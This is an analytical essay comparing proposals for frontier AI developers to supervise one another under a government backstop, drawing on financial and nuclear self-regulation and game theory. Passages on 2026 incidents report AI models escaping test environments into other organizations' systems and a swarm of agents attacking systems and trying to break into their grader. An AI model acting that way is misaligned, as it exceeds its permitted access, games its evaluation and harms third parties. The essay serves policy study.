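# AI developers supervising one another with government as a backstop: proposals, weaknesses and evidence from other industries

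## What peer supervision with a government backstop means

In peer supervision of artificial intelligence, the companies that build the most capable AI systems set safety rules for one another and check compliance, either directly or through a body they run and fund. A government backstop is the government's power to see what the companies are doing and, when their supervision of one another fails, to correct it, replace it or punish the companies.

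*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes what happens when a developer's finished model scores above an agreed threshold on a test of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Before release, the developer must send the results of further safety tests to a shared industry body. If the results are inadequate, the body demands more safeguards or blocks the release. If the developer releases the model anyway, the body can suspend it and impose fines that carry the force of federal law. If the body does nothing, a public agency can sue to suspend the model. In a variant, a rival developer's engineers do the review instead of the shared body's staff.

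The system therefore has to plan for two failures. A developer may break the rules, which the shared body deals with as its daily work. The body may also let a developer break them, out of friendliness or fear or for lack of staff, and only someone outside the industry can deal with that.

The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The group is small, and the threshold for belonging to it rises as models improve. Thomas guesses that a scheme of this kind would have perhaps a dozen members. The main industry association counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

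### Who writes the rules, who checks and who punishes

Self-regulation means that a firm or an industry writes and enforces its own rules. Such arrangements vary widely, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by who does each of three jobs.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm policing itself | The firm | Its own staff, sometimes with testers it has chosen | Its own managers |
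| A voluntary industry body | The member firms together | The body or the members, if anyone does | The body, whose last resort is expulsion |
| A supervised self-regulatory organization | The body, subject to a public agency's approval | The body's examiners, with the agency watching them | The body, and the agency if the body does not |
| Direct public regulation | The legislature or an agency | Government inspectors | The agency and the courts |

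OpenAI's 2023 approach to frontier risk belongs mostly in the top row. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares it with four other governance proposals. Company teams tracked catastrophic risks, filtered training data and looked for abuse after release, and outsiders did some testing. OpenAI has since disbanded one of those teams, which worked on keeping far more capable systems in line with human intentions, and it was free to do so because the safeguard was its own.

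AI developers already have a voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit founded in 2023. According to its page *Our mission*, member firms fund it and have representatives on its board, and its work is to identify good safety practices, advance research and help share information. In mid-2025, its *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and required applicants to provide evidence of safety reviews that could delay or suspend a model's deployment. Neither page mentions inspecting members after they join or penalizing them.

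A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members. A supervised SRO does so under a public agency that can change or overrule its decisions, as FINRA, the SRO for US brokerage firms, does under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas argues that the Forum would need statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight before it could act as a supervised SRO. If membership were voluntary, a developer that disliked a rule could leave, and the body could not force members to pay fines without statutory authority. Government oversight matters because a body with compulsory members and enforceable fines has considerable power, which the firms it supervises would otherwise control.

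Car safety is an example of direct regulation. A federal agency runs the crash tests itself, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The nearest American counterpart for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests frontier models. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the office's new name. The page lists voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of national-security risks and help with voluntary standards, but no power to block a release or fine anyone. The office's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

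Peer supervision covers the two middle rows of the table, and adding a backstop moves a scheme from the second row towards the third. Real cases do not always fit one row. No agency supervises the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an SRO through which US nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closely monitors the same plants. Thomas points out that the European Union's AI Act, though it is direct regulation, leaves technical standards to private bodies whose members come mostly from industry.

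### A rival as reviewer and an outside assessor

A developer can also pay an outside firm to test its models. Unless a rule requires otherwise, the developer chooses the firm, the scope of the work and what to do with a bad result. One remedy is for the government to license these assessors. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private assessor that holds such a license and is not run by developers. A California bill, SB-813, would set up a state commission to license IVOs and would give some protection from liability to developers who pass their assessments.

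Thomas has two objections to that bill. It gives developers no direct part in setting standards, so the people who know most about the models don't help decide what to test. Participation is also optional, so a company can skip the tests to ship sooner. The second objection applies more to this bill than to outside assessors in general, since a legislature could make verification compulsory. The first is harder to resolve because much of what a reviewer needs to know about training methods and capability tests is proprietary or is the working knowledge of people inside the laboratories, and government pay scales make those people hard to hire.

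A rival's engineers have that knowledge, but they also have reasons to misuse the position. They might look for trade secrets, drag out a review to delay a competitor's launch, or go easy on a competitor that will review their own employer next. Using peers instead of outsiders therefore adds expertise but reduces independence somewhat. An SRO can also use both, by writing the rules itself and leaving the testing to outside auditors.

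### Persuasion first, with harsher measures in reserve

The theory behind most of these designs comes from 1980s work on corporate crime. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) starts by observing that companies are often better at inspecting themselves than governments are. In 1968 the brokers' own association inspected 45 percent of its members, while the following year the SEC inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association. At an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed more than a week. The health department sent one person for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. These figures measure the amount of inspection but don't measure its honesty, and Braithwaite goes on to say that companies may be more capable than government of policing themselves without being more willing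 to do it.

His answer was enforced self-regulation, in which the government requires each company to write safety rules for its own circumstances. After hearing from citizens' groups, an agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The company then pays for its own inspection unit, and government inspectors spend their time checking that this unit is independent and tough. Breaking the approved rules becomes an offense. If managers overrule the inspection unit, its director must tell the agency or face criminal liability.

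Peer supervision borrows most of this but has competitors do the inspecting instead of a company's own staff. Part of Braithwaite's evidence for inside inspectors was that employees talked to them. A drug company executive told him that staff answered government inspectors' questions but volunteered nothing, while the company's own compliance staff could ask anyone anything. Employees would probably treat a visitor from a competitor as they treated the government inspector. Peer reviewers have technical skill but lack an insider's access, so a scheme's rules have to give them that access.

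*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) added the enforcement pyramid, the idea for which this literature is best known. The pyramid ranks a regulator's possible responses, with the mildest and most frequent at the wide base. In the book's example, an inspector first tries persuasion. If that fails, the next steps are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the firm's license and, at the tip, permanent loss of it. The regulator escalates only when the firm refuses to cooperate, and returns to milder responses when the firm complies. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the other side cheats, retaliating at once, and forgiving as soon as the cheating stops.

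A regulator that relies on one drastic penalty deters poorly, because firms can work out that it won't be used. Ayres and Braithwaite give the case of a regulator whose only weapon is to take a television station off the air, which is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offenses. In an invented example, breaking a rule saves a company $10 million, and being closed down would cost it $10 billion. If its managers put the chance of closure at one in 2,000, the expected loss is only $5 million, and they break the rule. If they instead see an even chance of a $50 million fine, the expected loss is $25 million, and they comply. Much of the deterrence therefore comes from the penalties in the middle of the pyramid. Escalation also removes the profit in stalling, since the penalty rises as a firm drags out negotiations.

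Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the further up the pyramid a regulator can go, the more it can settle by talking. They draw a second pyramid for whole industries, which rises from self-regulation through enforced self-regulation to direct government command, first with discretionary punishment and finally with mandatory punishment. This part of the theory bears most directly on peer supervision. If companies believe that a failure of self-regulation will bring government command on all of them, each has a reason to care whether its competitors behave, and the industry body has a reason to discipline any that don't.

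A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies found a cluster that held enormous powers and hardly ever used them, which fits the theory behind the enforcement pyramid. But by the study's own account, its data could not show which agencies were more effective, so the agencies that rarely used their powers may simply have been lenient. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) suggests that the pyramid owed part of its influence to giving practitioners a theoretical justification for the professional autonomy they wanted. In a later summary, *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite himself rates flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid.

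Tit-for-tat assumes many rounds, in which the regulator loses once to a cheat, retaliates, and does better from then on. Thomas argues for acting before release because some AI harms may be irreversible, and in that case even one loss may be too much. A regulator using a pyramid for frontier developers would therefore have to start escalating at early signs, such as a skipped test or a late report, well before anyone is hurt.

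Ayres and Braithwaite also use the word "backstop" in a narrower sense, for default rules that bind any firm that has not won approval for its own rules. A legislature can deliberately make the default harsh to give firms a strong reason to propose something better. For AI, the default might bar developers from releasing a frontier model without an approved testing plan. This kind of backstop applies until the developer wins approval, so no official has to decide that the industry has failed.

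### The decisions a scheme has to make

Anyone designing peer supervision has to settle six matters, and a weak answer to one can undo good answers to the rest.

1. Who joins. Thomas would have Congress compel membership above thresholds that could combine computing power, revenue and research spending. If joining is voluntary, the developer most in need of review can stay out.
2. Who writes the rules. Developers know what to test, and they also know which rules would be cheap for them and expensive for a newcomer. Thomas proposes a board on which each member firm has a seat alongside independent directors whom the supervising agency must approve.
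3. Who inspects. The candidates are a rival's staff, the shared body's own examiners and outside assessors, and whoever does it needs access to models that the public has not seen.
4. What happens to violators. The scheme needs penalties between a stern letter and a shutdown, and someone with legal authority to impose them.
5. What rivals may tell each other. A useful safety review exposes capabilities and perhaps launch dates, which are also things that competitors could use to collude.
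6. When government acts. Narayanan and colleagues left timing out of their comparison because the proposals they read rarely discussed the order in which different measures should come into play. A backstop cannot leave it out. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as failure by the industry body, how long the agency must wait before stepping in, and whether the model stays off the market in the meantime.

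## The proposals on the table

Between April and November 2026, a Harvard law student, the heads of two AI companies, a group of three developers and the White House each answered some of these six questions. They broadly agree that models should be tested for whether they help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or act outside their developers' control. They disagree most about the government's role, which is smallest in the plans that companies have begun to act on.

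### Congress first

Under Thomas's proposal, Congress would first create a supervising agency, which would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's self-regulatory organization. He wants a new agency because CAISI has its own work to do and existing candidates such as the Federal Trade Commission carry political baggage. The new agency could still draw on CAISI's expertise. Developers would fund the Forum through fees, which would allow it to offer market salaries. Staff on loan from the developers would sit on the committees that write the Forum's audit rules.

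Those rules could require a minimum period of testing before release, attacks by testers trying to make the model misbehave, a minimum share of revenue for safety, and outside audits. Thomas borrows FINRA's slow and fast procedures for changing rules. A full rule would go through public comment and agency review, with a statutory deadline measured in months. A small change, such as an updated test, would take effect at once, but the agency could suspend it within a set period (60 days in FINRA's case). The agency would also have the final say on rules and penalties, partly because the constitutional doctrine of private nondelegation limits how far Congress can hand public power to a private body.

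The makeup of the board is less settled. The SEC currently requires a majority of independent directors on the boards of financial SROs. If a dozen developers each held a seat, an independent majority would require 13 more directors, for a board of 25. Thomas wants a balance between developers and independent directors but doesn't specify a ratio, which would determine whether the developers could outvote everyone else.

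He thinks Congress could pass such a law because each side needs the other. Supporters of fast development want federal law to displace state AI laws, but they need the votes of people who want safety rules, who in turn can't get binding ones if the industry blocks every bill. The two sides had not made a deal by the end of September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described Congress as at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus was "elusive" and that technical progress had made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete.

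### A voluntary start under federal oversight

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body modeled on FINRA, under federal oversight and funded mostly by industry. The arrangement could start before any law required it. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download.

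The body would decide membership by testing models. A model that passed certain scores on a set of benchmarks would count as frontier-class, and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Thomas's thresholds of size and spending are easier to check in a company's accounts but would miss a very capable model that was trained cheaply. Benchmarks would catch that model if someone ran them before release. Hassabis would apply the rules to frontier models from any country, open or closed, and exempt everything below the threshold. An open model would be the hardest case, since a ban on deploying it in the United States would have little effect once its files are on the internet.

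Developers would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them with federal agencies and the national laboratories for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety guardrails. Developers would help write the first tests. The body would later write its own tests and keep them secret, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. The body would update the whole set perhaps every three months.

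Hassabis proposes making the tests mandatory once they have proved "effective and robust", so that a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. If the danger seemed serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers, a much larger power than testing their products.

The plan has two gaps. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could comply by handing over its model the day before launch. Testing would move from voluntary to compulsory only if somebody found that the tests work, but the essay doesn't specify who would decide this or by when. If the body itself decided, the developers on its board would have a say in whether their own obligations became binding.

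For a few weeks the plan seemed likely to go ahead. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis had heard "very positive" feedback from the administration, which had favored leaving AI alone until a scare over Anthropic's Mythos model. He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. A week later, Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that support was building, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said industry and the administration could soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator.

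The open dispute in July was over how much power the government should have. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described this as a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day. Amodei wanted this even though his own *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Both executives assumed there would be some kind of federal overseer.

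### Checking before release, and slowing down

Thomas's and Hassabis's plans place their main check just before release, but several of the incidents that alarmed the industry in 2026 happened earlier, during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A review that begins 30 days before launch would come too late to prevent such harm.

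On September 12, Amodei (2026) responded to these incidents in *We Must Pace the Frontier* with a plan that extends to training. He gave two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors, which had sped up progress sharply. Second, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to break into the program grading their performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

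Amodei's first step is for each frontier developer to host a team of outside evaluators with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He names METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, as a possible evaluator, and cites bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic has committed to this step and asked governments to require it of other developers. In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

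Under this plan, competitors write standards together, but outside evaluators inspect the companies. This keeps rivals' engineers out of the laboratory, and employee-like access gives the evaluators some of the insider knowledge that Braithwaite thought government inspectors lacked. The plan doesn't specify who picks the evaluators or who can dismiss them. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill could lose it by reporting an incident.

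Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, both responded favorably to the essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei promises in his essay that developers would keep their commercial advantage under pacing, which would considerably benefit the company in front. That benefit doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it does make the leading developer a poor choice to decide how fast everyone may go.

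### The stalled order and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a shared standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. They first wanted it to have federal oversight, as Hassabis had proposed. That version depended on an executive order, but a White House draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight.

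Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarizes what was public by September 28. SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and its working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. All three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so SAFA could cover fewer companies at launch than the Forum does.

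SAFA's enforcement powers remained undecided. It could presumably withdraw certification from auditors that did poor work, which would give it some leverage over them. It would have much less leverage over a developer that ignored an unfavorable audit, unless developers signed contracts that let SAFA penalize them. The arrangement is also somewhat circular, because a body set up by the developers would certify the auditors who judge them.

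SAFA resembles the first, voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan but lacks the public authority that was supposed to make the second stage compulsory. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory depends on the threat of government command even in a voluntary stage, and the loss of the executive order weakened that threat. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Bill Gates and others said in the same month that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

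### The Joint Commitment

On September 29, five days after the SAFA report, six companies signed a safety document at the White House. Mascellino calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as does Londono (2026) in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. These are almost certainly the same document, since the date, the signatories and the four points match. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

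Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes the chips that many developers use to train their models. The list includes xAI, which Thomas identified as the one major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, but not Forum members Amazon and Microsoft.

The text fills about a page and asks each company for four layers of control:

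1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems or gaining access to them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
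4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the company's teams and the auditors, and makes sure that fixes happen.

These layers amount to a firm policing itself with help from an auditor, with no competitor involved. The only part of the Joint Commitment that resembles peer supervision is the companies' agreement to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

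Unlike Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, the Joint Commitment does not require a company's inspection unit to tell a public agency when managers overrule it. The unit reports only to a committee of the company's own directors. On the day of the signing, as Basu recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A strong board committee might have forced a response to those warnings, but the Joint Commitment gives outsiders no way of knowing whether a committee has done its job.

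The document creates no legal requirement and has no enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Asked about oversight, Trump told reporters it was hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models. For misuse of AI, he pointed to the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, which mostly act after something has gone wrong.

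The signatories and their host described the document differently. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the document as a path to a self-regulatory standard and thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

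In November one signatory, Amodei, asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law it outlines has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also credits the White House document with advocating similar steps across the industry, which gives the document more credit than it deserves. An embedded evaluator would be there when something went wrong, whereas an auditor who assesses a company's controls may visit once a year and see what the company prepares.

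### Licensed assessors instead of peers

The main rival design assigns inspection to licensed IVOs rather than to the developers or their shared body. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB-813 take this approach, as do two older ideas, the regulatory markets of the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the private governance of the policy analyst Dean Ball. Thomas criticizes both older ideas, arguing that each turns into something like an SRO once its details are filled in.

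In a regulatory market, as he describes it, the government organizes an expert group that sets mandatory standards and licenses auditors. A developer needs an auditor's approval before deploying a model. The group specifies only results, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and each auditor works out how to measure them. Thomas objects that the group couldn't tell whether an auditor's verdicts were right without building and running its own tests, so two sets of people would do the same technical work. He would either have an SRO do the audits itself or keep the auditors but set requirements about process, which are easier to verify. However, a public body could limit the duplication by repeating only a sample of the audits, and even a small sample would discourage carelessness.

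Private governance encourages developers to join a government-certified private body by protecting members from some lawsuits. That protection has become more valuable. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If one member's safety lapse leads the government to decertify the body, every member loses protection, so each has a reason to join a strict body and watch the others. Thomas points out that the design also allows small bodies for specialized uses, where there would be few other members to keep watch.

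Decertification may also be too drastic to use, as closing the television station was in Ayres and Braithwaite's example. Stripping several large companies of legal protection because of one company's mistake would be hard to defend.

The usual objection to all these designs is that developers would choose their own auditors. Auditors are paid by the companies they audit, and a company that can choose among several licensed auditors can pick a lenient one. The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. If a dozen developers divided their work evenly among three auditors, each auditor would have four clients, and losing one would cost it a quarter of its income from developers. Licensing limits how lenient an auditor can safely be, provided the government is willing to revoke licenses. The licensing agency could address the problem more directly by assigning auditors to developers,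 which would remove the choice while keeping the private expertise.

The objection also applies to the peer schemes. Companies following the Joint Commitment would hire their own external auditors, and SAFA would let a body created by its members certify auditors. An SRO with compulsory membership is less open to the objection because each developer answers to a single body and can't leave it for a more lenient one. But developers help choose the SRO's board, so instead of selecting an inspector, they help select the people who write the inspector's instructions.

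Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for an independent standards board. Such a board would write the rules independently, whereas licensed auditors would only apply them. Thomas's objection to SB-813, that people outside the laboratories may not know what to test, also applies here. A compromise along the lines of Hassabis's timetable would have developers advise on the first tests while the board hires enough technical staff to write later ones without them.

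### A mutual insurer

Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has proposed a mutual insurer in which developers review one another's incidents. Policyholders own a mutual insurer, so when one member causes a loss, the others help pay for it. This gives each member a financial reason to want the others to be careful. Reviewing past incidents also raises fewer commercial problems than reviewing an unreleased model. Such a group could learn from failures that did little damage, such as the test escapes of 2026.

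Thomas doubts that insurance can be the main safeguard. Private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial airliner, and the government provides further cover above that amount. A loss of $200 billion, at the low end of what Amodei fears from a hostile swarm of agents, would be 400 times the nuclear policy. Frontier developers are rich enough to fund a bigger pool than nuclear operators have, but a payout doesn't undo irreversible harm.

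Insurers of computer systems have a mixed record too. They recently improved their customers' security after decades of failure, mostly by insisting on long-established habits such as installing software updates promptly. Thomas infers that insurance is good at eliminating the worst practices, but frontier AI needs someone to identify the best ones. A mutual insurer could therefore support any of the other schemes by charging more to members with bad incident records, without replacing the body that decides whether a model is safe to release.

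### The schemes side by side

The table compares the schemes on the six decisions. The entries for regulatory markets and private governance follow Thomas's account of them.

| Scheme | Who joins | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | Penalties | What rivals share | The government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's supervised SRO | Every developer above a legal threshold | The Forum, with agency approval | The Forum, with outside auditors if it wishes | Fines, suspension of a model, a ban on operating | Staff who write audit rules together | Approves rules and can sue if the Forum does nothing |
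| Hassabis's standards body | Developers whose models pass set benchmark scores; voluntary at first | The body, advised by developers | The body, federal agencies and national laboratories | None at first; later, no US deployment without a pass | Models go to the body, not to rivals | Oversees the body and later makes testing compulsory |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Anthropic first, then all frontier developers | Developers in democratic countries, with government support | Embedded outside evaluators | Would depend on legislation | Common standards and limits on pace | Requires evaluators and makes coordination lawful |
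| SAFA, as reported | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to begin with | SAFA | Outside auditors that SAFA certifies | Undecided | Common standards for reporting incidents | None |
| Joint Commitment | Six signatories | Each company, with regular joint meetings | An internal team and an external auditor | None | Best practices | Hosted the signing; may legislate later |
| Regulatory markets | Every developer that needs approval to deploy | A government-organized expert group | Licensed private auditors | No deployment without approval | Nothing required | Sets results and licenses auditors |
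| Private governance | Developers that want legal protection | Competing private bodies | The private bodies | Loss of legal protection | Depends on the body | Certifies and decertifies the bodies |

Several of these schemes could be combined. Congress could recognize SAFA instead of the Forum as the SRO in Thomas's plan, or a public agency could license the auditors that SAFA certifies. In either case, a public body would need the power to reject SAFA's decisions, and the three companies would have to accept federal oversight after launch, which they had sought beforehand but did not get.

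## Deciding whether peer supervision is needed

The case for peer supervision usually combines four claims, which Thomas sets out together. A developer that spends more on safety than its rivals is at a competitive disadvantage. People inside the laboratories know things that no agency knows. Rules have to change faster than Congress can amend a statute. And some of the possible harms are irreversible, or so large that nobody could pay for them. Each claim has some merit, but only the one about inside knowledge is a reason to have competitors do the supervising. The first supports common rules, the third flexible rules and the fourth checks before release, all of which a public agency might also provide.

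### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either race or be careful, which means holding a model back until its safeguards are ready. The payoffs below are invented. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher is better.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each. If both were careful, they would get 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Better information doesn't solve it, because even if A knew that B was being careful, A would still gain 2 by racing. The payoffs have to change, for instance through a penalty of more than 2 for racing.

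The game changes if a lone racer gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers avoid a model that skipped its tests. A now prefers being careful if B is careful, by 3 to 2, but still prefers racing if B races, by 1 to 0. Each developer wants to do what the other does, which makes this an assurance game. If A believes that B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1 + *p*. A should therefore be careful whenever *p* is above one half. Inspections that raise *p* above that level would be enough, without any fines.

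Assurance gets harder as the group grows. Suppose the payoffs are the same and a single racer is enough to leave the careful developers with nothing. If each rival is independently 90 percent likely to be careful, the chance that five rivals all are is 59 percent, and being careful still has the higher expected payoff. With 11 rivals, as in the dozen-member scheme Thomas has in mind, the chance falls to 31 percent and racing becomes the better choice. For care to remain the better choice, each rival would have to be about 94 percent likely to be careful. Assurance also fails if even one developer has the original payoffs, because that developer will race whatever it learns about the others, and the others will then do better by racing too.

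### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The main evidence that the laboratories are in the first game is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development and deployment if required safeguards weren't ready. The company had made that commitment in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched required safeguards to levels of model capability. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, and separately what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone.

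Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Thomas concludes that competition left Anthropic no choice, a stronger claim than the company itself makes. In its policy, the company concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also reports that it had introduced safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on its own, at reasonable cost. Its tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for any single company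 to put in place. A developer with no competitors would have faced both of these problems, though it could have waited.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real and prefer an honest policy to one that nobody would follow. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will use it as an excuse. They add that Anthropic should, by its own logic,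 be pushing harder for regulation.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the episode as a matter of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises. That reading matters for peer supervision even if the revision was sensible, because assurance depends on developers believing one another, and rivals will trust a company's next promise less if it has withdrawn an earlier one.

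### Telling the two games apart

The same policy also contains evidence for the assurance game. In an appendix that was still in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It would delay its own development and deployment until it could do so. A developer in the assurance game would make this promise, but so might one in a prisoner's dilemma, which would like its rivals to be careful while it races. The promise also requires little of Anthropic for now, because the company is unlikely to get strong evidence about every competitor without some system of inspection.

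The other developers' records are mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, which suggests that one company's care can encourage another's. But publishing a framework takes little effort, and Thomas reports that OpenAI responded to competition by cutting the time it spent on safety testing before release. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), finds that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

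Better evidence would come from watching developers that know their rivals are being careful. If several of them exchanged verified test results and one still shortened its own tests, that developer would be in a prisoner's dilemma. If testing periods grew longer once verification began, an assurance game would be the better description. It would also help to know how much business a developer loses if it alone delays a model to be careful. Export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks in the summer of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The share of customers who moved to rivals in those weeks and stayed there would give a rough estimate.

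In July, laboratory staff signed a letter asking for both remedies, in the form of tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Verification would be enough in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs binding rules. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that developers must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had argued a month earlier that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in the lead.

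Whether peer supervision is needed probably depends on how much a safeguard costs the developer. Anthropic could afford filters that block dangerous biological questions whether or not its rivals had them. But a developer that delays a model for several months can lose customers to a competitor. Peer review without penalties might therefore be enough to spread the cheaper safeguards, but it probably wouldn't persuade a developer to hold back a finished model for half a year.

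### Whether one developer's disaster harms the others

Nuclear operators supervise one another partly because an accident at one plant threatens them all. If an accident at one AI developer would also threaten the others, each has a reason to care how its rivals behave, even without a law.

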